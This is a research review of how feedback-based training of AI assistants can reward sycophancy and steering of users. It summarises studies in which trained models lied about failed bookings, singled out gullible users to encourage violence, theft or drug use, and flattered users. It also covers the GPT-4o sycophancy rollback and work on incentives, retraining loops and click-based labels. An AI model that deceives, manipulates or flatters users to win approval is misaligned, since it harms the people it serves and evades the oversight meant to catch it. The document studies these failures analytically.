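| Booking assistance | 2 | To hide a failed booking or talk the user out of making one |
| Advice on actions | 2 | To leave out risks so that the user goes ahead |

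Only therapy talk and political questions directly test training on one response at a time. In the settings with two turns, the researchers averaged the ratings over the conversation and trained on every response in the conversations they selected, so the first response got credit for the second rating, as it would under a session objective. In the advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and tended to rate later responses higher, which gave the model a long-term incentive to push them toward it.

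The model quickly became harmful in those settings too. Before training, it almost always behaved well in therapy conversations, but within a few rounds it was encouraging violence, theft and substance abuse. In one case, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The model called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. On political questions, the model was sycophantic before training and became more so.

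KTO finds better-scoring behaviour only through random variation in the model's own responses, so the researchers were surprised that it overcame the safety training so easily. They found similar harm in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was unstable and didn't cause significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. They think this means their method was too weak for long conversations, so the result doesn't show that long horizons are safe.

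### Targeting the users who reward it

In a further version of therapy talk, only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. The others rated such responses badly. A short profile of each user, like the memory a chatbot keeps, described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

Even when just 2% of users were gameable, single-turn training taught the model to pick them out and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The profile didn't need to mention gullibility. When gameable users differed only in liking red instead of blue, the model learned to use favourite colour as the cue. When the researchers removed the profiles and made the two groups hard to tell apart, the model struggled to distinguish them with one turn but did so easily with two. A first exchange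 can therefore help a model work out which kind of user it is talking to.

This kind of targeting is harder when paid raters give the scores, because the model usually has no information about them. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, but it can't adapt to a particular rater. An assistant with a memory and a thumbs-up button has much more information about the person rating it.

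Williams and colleagues also read the reasoning that their trained models wrote in a private scratchpad. Although training had not included any written reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful responses as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. Some traces described manipulating or deceiving users for their own benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its response, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about whether the models aimed to manipulate.

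### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The researchers added standard safety data to each round of training, but harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little, even when that data made up 75% of the mix.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The model trained without the filter told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the model then tried to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is close to the steering at issue, because the model avoids a rated failure by changing what the user wants. However, it happened with two turns, so it doesn't show that per-request training would teach the same thing.

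In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples. The model still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that the filter let through.

Standard tests often missed the harmful behaviour, with the trained models scoring about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores didn't differ at all, because the benchmarks didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't fix the behaviour.

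### The objection that the users were simulated

The obvious objection is that all of these ratings came from simulated users. The researchers wrote the instructions for those users, and so decided in advance that some would approve of harmful responses. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the researchers made sure that the incentive was present. The experiment then showed that the training method could reveal the incentive and that the model would pursue it.

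Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails. They reply that 2% of users giving this kind of bad feedback was enough to produce their result. Some people like to hear that they are right, and many rate a response before they see its consequences. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and others that found similar effects with human annotators in lower-stakes tasks.

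The reply defends the warning well. If a few percent of users reward harmful validation, a company that trains on their feedback should expect trouble. But the reply does not estimate how many real users do this, or how strong the effect would be when developers mix user feedback with other signals.

The experiment is also weaker evidence that responses change the person who scores them. In therapy talk, users arrived wanting to do something harmful and approved when the model agreed, so their standards didn't need to change. The researchers call this behaviour feedback *gaming* and keep the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to what a user values. The one-turn results strongly support the claim that per-request training can teach a model to exploit users' weaknesses, but they don't show what those users would have asked for next, because there was no second turn to measure.

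### Newer models and real people

Later work provides similar evidence but has its own gaps. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would win over an audience. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personalities compared two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the one the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of the messages. Every message stood alone, so no later score could have influenced the training.

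Harmful content became more common in nine out of ten comparisons. Among Qwen's social media posts, the share with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% under the second method. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Seeing two messages side by side didn't protect the audience from made-up claims like this, because the rival message didn't have to correct them.

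El and Zou found that approval and harmful content usually rose together, but not always. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading under the first method, from 0.9% to 1.4%, while their win rate against the original model barely changed. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation than before.

In the one test on people, participants shown pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This confirms that training on simulated approval can win real approval. Most of the advantage must have come from something other than deception, because only 2.6% of that model's pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.3%.

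Han and colleagues ran Meta's experiment entirely with real users, testing each version of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts. The version trained most strongly to earn heart reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The reward model also tended to give refusals low scores even when refusing was right, because users rarely gave them hearts. Approval for single responses can therefore reward a model for telling users what they want to hear, although a heart doesn't show whether the response changed the user or just pleased them.

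*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also tested manipulation directly on people, measuring changes in the beliefs and behaviour of participants in the US, UK and India. Whether approval training teaches a model to manipulate is a separate question.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed assistant is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI wrote that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

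OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and others involved memory and fresher data. The company believes the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

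This is what the argument about approval predicts, and it happened to a leading company with real users, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed. Its post-mortems also don't report whether users asked for different things after being flattered, though a person whose anger the model had fuelled may well have gone on to ask for help with an angry message.

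OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if flattery works like clickbait, pleasing people at first and annoying them later. But if flattery makes some users more dependent on praise, their long-term satisfaction could go up, and giving it more weight would then reward the flattery more.

OpenAI's checks before launch had the same weakness as the training. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it based on their approval.

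## The case that retraining and model selection bring steering back

Companies release a version of an assistant, collect data while people use it, train the next version partly on that data, and compare candidates before choosing which to release. Each version influences what its users ask, so it also influences the data developers use to train and judge later versions. Some researchers argue that this restores the incentive to steer users, which training on one request at a time had removed.

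Choosing between versions of the assistant by their results with live users rewards it for shaping those users. Retraining on data that the assistant has shaped can shape users further, but mostly without rewarding the assistant for it.

### A model that changes its own data

Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data developers later use to evaluate and retrain them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with the example of a bank that estimates how likely each borrower is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

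Write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z, where a lower loss is better. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice because changing the model changes both how well it handles the data and what the data are.

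A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it brings about. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it brings about itself. Retraining a stable model gives the same model back, even if a different one would have changed the data in a way that led to a lower loss.

One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples is a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. For one kind of coin, the model forecasts a chance of ½ + θ, and the true chance is ½ + μ + εθ. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. The stable model then has θ = 0.25, and its forecast of 75% matches the true chance. The optimal model has θ = ⅓ and forecasts 83%, although the true chance rises only to 77%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because a more lopsided coin is easier to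 predict. The optimal forecast therefore overstates the true chance, much like the self-fulfilling bank-run forecast that Oesterheld and colleagues described.

### What retraining follows and what it drops

A developer who wants to lower the performative risk needs its gradient, which gives the direction in which the risk changes fastest. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split it into two parts:

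∇PR(θ) = ∇₁ + ∇₂

∇₁ is the effect of changing the model while the data stay the same, and ∇₂ is the effect of the resulting change in the data. Ordinary training follows only ∇₁ because it treats the collected data as fixed. Per-request optimization does the same when it takes requests already in the pool, compares possible responses to each, and ignores how those responses affect later requests.

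Suppose a setting t controls how readily an assistant offers follow-ups, and the assistant's loss is (t − 1)² + v. The first term measures how far its responses fall short on the current request, and v measures how hard the requests are. Suppose also that users send easier requests when the assistant makes more offers, so v is 1 minus 0.4 times the deployed model's t.

Retraining treats v as fixed. The loss is lowest at t = 1 for any value of v, so retraining settles there. A developer who instead releases many versions and keeps the one with the lowest realised loss minimizes (t − 1)² + 1 − 0.4t, which is lowest at t = 1.2.

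| How the developer sets t | t | Shortfall on the current request | Difficulty of requests | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Choosing versions by realised loss | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Both assistants shape their users, since requests would have a difficulty of 1 if the assistant never offered anything. But retraining would have settled at t = 1 even if users had never reacted, so it didn't reward the assistant for shaping them. The extra 0.2 is steering, because it makes responses worse and helps only by making later requests easier.

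*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) divides any such improvement into learning, which lowers the loss on current data, and steering, which moves the data somewhere more favourable. Going from 1.0 to 1.2 raises the loss on current data by 0.04, but steering lowers it by 0.08. The paper also describes search methods that release slightly altered models, observe the resulting losses and move toward the versions with lower loss. Comparing versions of an assistant on live users is a crude form of this search.

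Most of this literature treats missing the optimum as a defect. For example, *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) proves that plain retraining can be suboptimal even when the data shift in a simple way, and corrects this by adding a penalty term to the training objective. Someone worried about steering would prefer to leave the defect in place, because correcting it would move the assistant in the example from 1.0 to 1.2.

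### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues also work out when successive versions converge on a stable model. Their condition uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, roughly the least work needed to turn one pile of data into the other.
- β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the model change.
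- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A high value means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round, so retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the stable value of 0.25.

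If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Each new model is exactly wrong, so the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0. Izzo and colleagues describe a case where retraining in small steps can settle at twice the optimal setting, while full retraining jumps back and forth between the two ends of the allowed range.

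Stable and optimal models are close together if the model has little influence on its data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the loss changes with the data. In the follow-up example, L is 1, ε is 0.4 and γ is 2, so the distance can be at most 0.4, and it is actually 0.2. An assistant that hardly affects what people ask would therefore gain little from steering, even if its developers chose versions by realised loss.

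These theorems assume a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A language model's loss doesn't have this shape, so for language models the results are only a guide to what might happen.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. It displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them for longer, so watch time depends on both the video's quality q and the prediction f, and averages αq + βf. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

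f_new = (αq + β·f_old) / (1 + δ)

This converges if |β| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control any amount of positive feedback. The predictions end up proportional to quality, but they can be much too large. With β = 0.9 and no penalty, they settle at ten times αq. Users' slight initial preference can then look ten times as strong, even though training never rewarded the model for strengthening it.

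Hardt lists chatbots and AI assistants among the systems whose users react to predictions, but the analysis of language models concerns training on a mixture of real and generated text, not users who change their requests. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer with an experiment on a router, which decides which responses a language-model system samples and so shapes the data for its own next update. The experiment found that errors in earlier versions carry over into later ones, and that standard estimates of uncertainty can fail to account for this even after repeated retraining. This supports the general idea of a loop, but the experiment doesn't measure influence on people either.

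### How retraining could strengthen flattery

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never show that a different model would be better. A company that looks only at its own logs has a similar problem. If its assistant has got users into the habit of asking for cover letters, the logs will show that many users are happy with their cover letters, but not whether a different assistant would have served them better.

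Retraining on those logs might also make the assistant flatter more. In the earlier example, a single tendency, warmth, led to both flattering verdicts on business plans and gushing cover letters. Each business-plan request in training changed warmth by −0.01, and each cover-letter request changed it by +0.02. With four business plans for every cover letter, the changes add up to −0.02 for every five requests, so warmth decreases.

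Suppose a flattering version goes live, and so many users accept its offer that the next pool has three cover letters for every four business plans. The pushes add up to +0.02, so the next version is warmer and probably brings in even more cover letters. No update was based on comparing what users asked after honest and flattering verdicts. But flattery has still spread because of the requests it brought in, so this is a borderline case of steering.

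This loop requires the same tendency in both places, a coincidence that Demski considered fragile. Such a coincidence seems more likely for a broad trait like warmth than for an elaborate plan.

### Krueger and colleagues' two tests

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a model's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes. They worried that an incentive to cause such shifts might stay hidden under one training method and appear under another, so they built two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if the method revealed it.

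In the prediction test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A model that does this scores worse now but has an easier task later.

The other test is a game against the agent's own past self, based on the prisoner's dilemma. The agent can't see its previous move, but its reward depends on it:

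| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more on the current move but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per move, while one that always defects earns −½. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent for its current reward only, so defection is, unusually, the good result. Cooperation would mean that training had revealed the incentive to influence the future.

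After plain learners passed both tests, Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same and each learner's updates were still short-sighted, but large populations often failed both tests. In the game, they learned to cooperate with their future selves. Failure was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying.

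### Two ways a short-sighted method can fail

One explanation is that selection works over a longer timescale than the updates. If the trainer compares learners after ten moves, a learner whose ninth move improved its tenth has an advantage, even though no update credited the ninth move for that. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learning method that maximized total reward over the last several moves. The agents cooperated only when the total covered more than one move.

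Population-based training, however, failed the game even when it compared learners after every move. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the cause was a correlation between a learner's current and previous moves. A steady cooperator has probably just cooperated, so it earns 0, while a steady defector has probably just defected, so it earns −½. Ranking them by one move therefore favours the cooperator, although either would have earned more on that move by defecting. A learner that switches to defection earns ½ only on the first move after the switch.

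They used Q-learning to show that this mechanism can work alone. Q-learning estimates an average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They set the discount factor to zero, so that future rewards were ignored, and had the agent explore at random 10% of the time. If the previous move was equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But the averages combine periods when the agent mostly defected with periods when it mostly cooperated. Most defections then follow other defections and earn −½, while most cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. The two estimates can end up nearly equal, and the agent may go on cooperating.

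The agent learned to cooperate in 3 of 5 runs, choosing cooperation on about 80–90% of moves, and in 10 of 30 runs in a larger set that included those five. The researchers had to set up the start artificially, by giving the agent one made-up memory of defecting after a defection and setting its first "previous move" to cooperation. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is weak evidence that such failures are common.

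For assistants, the danger from this correlation depends on how the trainer compares responses. GRPO compares several responses to the same conversation, so they share the same past and the correlation can't favour one of them. Learning from individual thumbs-ups in different conversations is riskier. A flattering reply may often appear in a conversation that earlier flattery has already made easy, and get a thumbs-up mostly for that reason.

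### The news recommender and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article always increased their interest in that kind of article, and user types that liked what they saw became more likely to use the site. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time. In some runs, they also compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps and copied the best.

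Over 20 trials, selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. At low accuracy, the shifts were smaller with selection than with plain training. Perhaps a recommender has to predict clicks fairly well before the gain from changing its users becomes noticeable.

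The simulation shows that selection can add to the effect recommendations have on people, even if nobody changes what the recommender is scored on. It assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't show how much they do. The result depended on the user types being about equally common at the start and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests.

The researchers tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves learners between several copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next task easier, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both tests, swapping brought behaviour close to that of plain learners, although populations of ten still cooperated on up to 20% of moves when the trainer compared them after every move. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

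In the recommender, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shifts, and it made learning harder when there was no selection step. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies diverge. A recommender adapted to one group of users may do badly when moved to a group with different tastes.

A company could try something similar by randomly assigning a version of its assistant to each request instead of to each user. If one version used flattery to get an easy follow-up request, the other version would often be the one to answer it. But users would have to put up with an assistant whose manner kept changing, and the method would do little about habits that both versions encourage.

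### Which of these loops exist around real assistants

Outer selection means choosing between model versions or training settings by their results over many requests. Whether it rewards steering depends on where the requests come from. If developers compare versions on a fixed list of prompts, every version answers the same requests, so a version can't score better by making later requests easier. In an A/B test, developers give two versions to different random groups of users. Users write their next requests after reading their version's responses, so the results include that version's effect on those requests.

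In the café example, suppose one version of the assistant always gives the honest response A and another always gives the flattering response B. On the first request, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.78. Over the whole session, A averages 0.70 and B averages 0.84, so a developer who compares session averages will release the version that gives B.

This can happen even if the developer doesn't deliberately measure sessions. An ordinary average of approval per response gives the same 0.70 and 0.84, because B's users are sending easier requests. A retention metric, which counts how many users come back, covers an even longer period. Being useful would raise a version's score, but so would making people reliant on it.

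Companies have documented some of these loops. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that an A/B test with users helped persuade the company to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o. OpenAI also trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live users, and Meta's work on heart reactions went from deployment to training data and back to deployment at least once.

It is less clear whether companies choose versions by retention, or how often they retrain on requests that their assistants prompted. OpenAI's account, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), lists "fresher data" among the changes to GPT-4o, but that could mean recent news as easily as users' chats. Developers also choose between checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in training. That choice would reward steering if it were based on live results rather than tests on fixed prompts.

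### The episode that trainers name and the span that training rewards

Whether an assistant's training is short-sighted depends on which parts of the process count as training. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "episode", a term from reinforcement learning. The *intuitive episode* is the natural-seeming unit of behaviour that trainers have chosen, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training pressures the model to care about the consequences of an action.

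Suppose training runs from January 1 to July 1. The incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update could have depended on anything that happened after July 1. It may be much shorter, but trainers can't make it shorter just by calling something an episode.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The trainers call each day an episode, but if training teaches the agent to give the points away, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. As Carlsmith understands it, the simplest policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely, teach the agent to take the 1 point. Krueger and colleagues' results with Q-learning show that one can't assume this of every method that ignores future rewards.

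An extra layer of selection can also lengthen the span over which training optimises. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go. The trainers then keep whichever agent did best in the last game. If an agent could do better in that game by sacrificing earlier ones, selection would favour doing so, even if each update were based on a single game.

For an assistant trained on single responses, the intuitive episode is one request, and the training updates may reward nothing that happens after it. But if the company chooses a version after a two-week A/B test, the process as a whole rewards some consequences up to two weeks later. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would lengthen that period if the company used long-term satisfaction to choose between versions. The MONA theorem could still hold for every update, because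 it doesn't cover the choice of which model to release.

A rater's forecast doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode in Carlsmith's sense. If an overseer rates a response higher because it will probably help the user next month, what actually happens next month doesn't affect the update. Carlsmith adds that training on good forecasts could still produce a model that pursues long-term goals, as Ngo argued against Shah.

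### How much pressure a few version choices carry

The main reply to this case comes from Carlsmith, who argues that outer loops may select much more weakly than gradient descent, the process that updates the model during training. Simple arithmetic supports this. Choosing the best of four versions once a month supplies at most 2 bits of information each time, or 24 bits a year. By comparison, Baldo and colleagues scored 102,400 separate replies in one small experiment.

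Izzo and colleagues' method also illustrates the difficulty. It estimates the missing part of the gradient, ∇₂, by comparing the data that appeared under earlier versions of the model. For a model with p adjustable parameters, it needs records from at least p earlier versions. A large language model has billions of parameters, so the method would need records from billions of earlier versions, more than any company will release.

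Krueger and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since population-based training needed large populations and frequent copying to produce much cooperation. That method copies successful learners' parameters many times within one training run, which gives it far more control than a company has when it adjusts a few settings between releases. An A/B test is therefore very unlikely to create an elaborate manipulation strategy that none of the candidates already had.

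But if the candidates already differ in how much they flatter, selection only has to pick a more flattering one. The GPT-4o update had become sycophantic during training, and it only had to do better in the A/B test once. Small preferences can also add up. Suppose four candidates differ at random, and differences in flattery explain a tenth of the variation in their test results. The winner will on average be about a third of a standard deviation more flattering than a candidate picked at random. If each new set of candidates starts from the last winner and varies as much as before, flattery will rise by about three standard deviations on average over ten rounds.

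The argument from billions of parameters is also weaker when developers tune one broad setting, such as how much weight training gives to thumbs-ups or how readily the assistant offers follow-ups. In the earlier example, releasing versions at t = 1.0 and t = 1.1 gives losses of 0.60 and 0.57. Those two results are enough for the developer to decide to turn the setting up, but the developer can't tell from the losses alone that the improvement came from users asking for easier things.

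A company could check whether its A/B tests favor steering by separating new users' first requests from their later ones. New users write their first request before either version has influenced them, so a version that loses on first requests but wins on later ones may be steering users. It may also just be better at long conversations. To tell the difference, the company would have to compare both versions on the same later requests. There is very little public evidence on the size of such effects. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) knew of no work that had built a dataset by deploying a series of real models and recording how the data changed under each.

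## Should a response be scored by what the user does next?

If developers label each response in training by what the user does next, they can put much more pressure on an assistant to shape its users than they do by occasionally choosing between versions. This next-message label might be 1 if the user replies or clicks a suggested question, and 0 if not.

Each response still gets a single score, with no credit for later scores. But that score is now

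r(x₁, y₁) = g(x₂)

where x₂ is the user's next request and g is the rule that turns it into a label. An optimizer that ignores everything after this score still raises the average of g(x₂), so it optimizes the next request directly. The MONA theorem doesn't cover a score of this kind.

In the café example, suppose the label is 1 if the user sends another request. 40% of users do so after the honest response A, and 70% after the flattering response B, which offers to write a cover letter. The average is 0.55, so training pushes B up by 0.15 and A down by 0.15, even if users like B no better than A. When responses were scored on approval alone, the push toward flattery was only 0.01.

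### Chai's labels

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company used its logs to make people talk for longer. They tried three kinds of label:

- Continuation. A response counts as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages. With K = 2, the first eight responses in a ten-message conversation pass and the last two fail.
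- No retry. A response passes if the user doesn't press the button that replaces it with another one.
- Star rating. The app asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars.

A small reward model learned to predict the label from the recent conversation. The chatbot, a fine-tuned version of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, generated four candidate responses to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. The company didn't retrain the chatbot, but selecting responses this way influences what the user reads in a similar way to training.

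To measure retention, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. These are the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

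The paper's headline figures are conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, but the label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Perhaps some people drawn into a longer chat don't enjoy it enough to come back, whereas people who rarely need to retry are getting what they wanted. Training on a label tied to the user's next message can therefore be a poor way to reach even the company's own long-term goal.

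Star ratings had a much smaller effect. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, and one trained to predict three or more lengthened them by 9.8%. In another test, a reward model trained on 12 million examples with a continuation label lengthened conversations by 51%. Users gave four stars to 84% of the responses they rated, so the reward model probably could learn little from the four-star label.

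These results are good evidence that next-message labels affect whether users write again. They are weaker evidence of anything sinister. People came to the app to be entertained, and better stories and cliffhangers both get more replies. The tests measured how long people stayed but not their reasons for staying.

The choice of label can even reverse the habit a chatbot learns. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye more often when it was rewarded for heart reactions from users. Under Chai's continuation label, a response that prompts a goodbye gets a 0.

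### What a next move reveals about a response

Developers like these labels because they are cheap to collect and because a user's behaviour can contain information that a rating lacks, though that information is hard to extract. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers labels such as copying, liking or sharing a response. It assumes that a user who copies a response both liked it and took the trouble to act. If 80% of users like an answer and a quarter of those copy it, the copy rate is 20%. Another answer might please only 50% of users but contain code that nearly all of them need to copy. Training on raw copy rates would favour the second answer, even though fewer users liked it.

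What a user says in reply can be more informative than the fact that they replied. For example, "No, I meant the 2024 figures" identifies a mistake and gives the correction. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for this kind of feedback in two large collections of real conversations. Training on what users said, as well as on whether they sounded pleased, improved answers to short test questions written by people, but not to longer and more complex ones.

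Reading the content of the user's next message also changes which requests earn a reward. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model directly on users' follow-up messages. When the follow-up is unrelated to the response, such as a sudden arithmetic question, the training signal is close to zero. A model therefore gains almost nothing by provoking just any reply, whereas Chai's continuation label would reward it for doing so.

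Steering could still be rewarded under such a method if it prevents a correction. The café user who believes the flattering verdict has no complaint and asks for the cover letter, while the user who got the honest response may argue about the rent. A developer would need to know whether the plan was really ready before they could tell whether a follow-up came from a satisfied user or a misled one.

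### Training a model to write the user's next request

Many assistants show a few follow-up questions under each response. When a user clicks one, it becomes their next request. A model trained on those clicks learns to write requests that users will accept as their own.

At the Chinese search company Baidu, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompting to Alignment*, began with a prompt that asks for the queries users are most likely to click. They then trained a predictor on 14 days of click logs and used its estimates as the reward. If several suggestions can be clicked independently, the chance of at least one click is

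1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

where p₁ to p_N are the predicted chances for the separate suggestions. Three suggestions with a 10% chance each give 27%. The system achieved over 60% more clicks than language models without this training. It also needed some repairs, because the predictor favoured longer queries and the model produced near-copies of whatever was popular.

Later that year, *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared actual and predicted clicks as training signals for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. On Baidu's general suggestion task, using actual clicks to choose the pairs reduced the click rate by 1.4%, while using predicted clicks raised it by 60%. One user's click is mostly noise, which the predictor reduces by averaging over many users.

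Training on predicted clicks alone also made the suggestions more alike, lowering their diversity score from 86 to 66. The full method gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in predicted clicks and adds pairs that reward variety. It raised clicks by 70%, kept the diversity score at 86, and raised the relevance score from 81 to 95.

After each round of training, Baidu's model writes different suggestions from those in the click logs. To try to correct for this, the researchers also retrain the predictor with more weight, up to a limit, on old suggestions that the new model is more likely to produce. This doesn't correct for changes in the users, who may have picked up new interests from the suggestions they clicked.

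### A click pipeline step by step

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, describe the whole process for Cici, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. It works as follows:

1. A prompted language model reads the conversation and writes three suggestions. The company puts this version online to collect its first clicks.
2. A large "teacher" model learns to imitate single suggestions that users clicked. It writes many candidates for each conversation, and a filter groups them into varied sets of three. The production model then trains on 100,000 examples.
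3. A reward model trains on 950,000 pairs, each with one suggestion that a user clicked and one that the user ignored. People tend to click whatever comes first, so the researchers keep only cases where the clicked suggestion was lower in the list, and pair it with one above it.
4. Reinforcement learning, again with GRPO, updates the production model on 100,000 further prompts.
5. The company tests the new model on live users, whose clicks can then supply data for later training.

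The reward model in the third step gives each suggestion a mean score μ and a spread s, because the same person might click today and not tomorrow. The chance that a user prefers the first suggestion to the second is approximately

σ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + (π/8)(s₁² + s₂²)) )

Here π is the number 3.14. With a lead of 1 point and both spreads at 1, the formula gives 68%, compared with 73% in the Bradley-Terry model. More uncertainty moves the estimate closer to 50%.

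Besides this model's score, the reward used in reinforcement learning covers variety, length and language, and another language model judges quality. A further term penalizes text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. When Yin and colleagues removed that term, the model sometimes produced malformed strings that scored well but were useless as suggestions.

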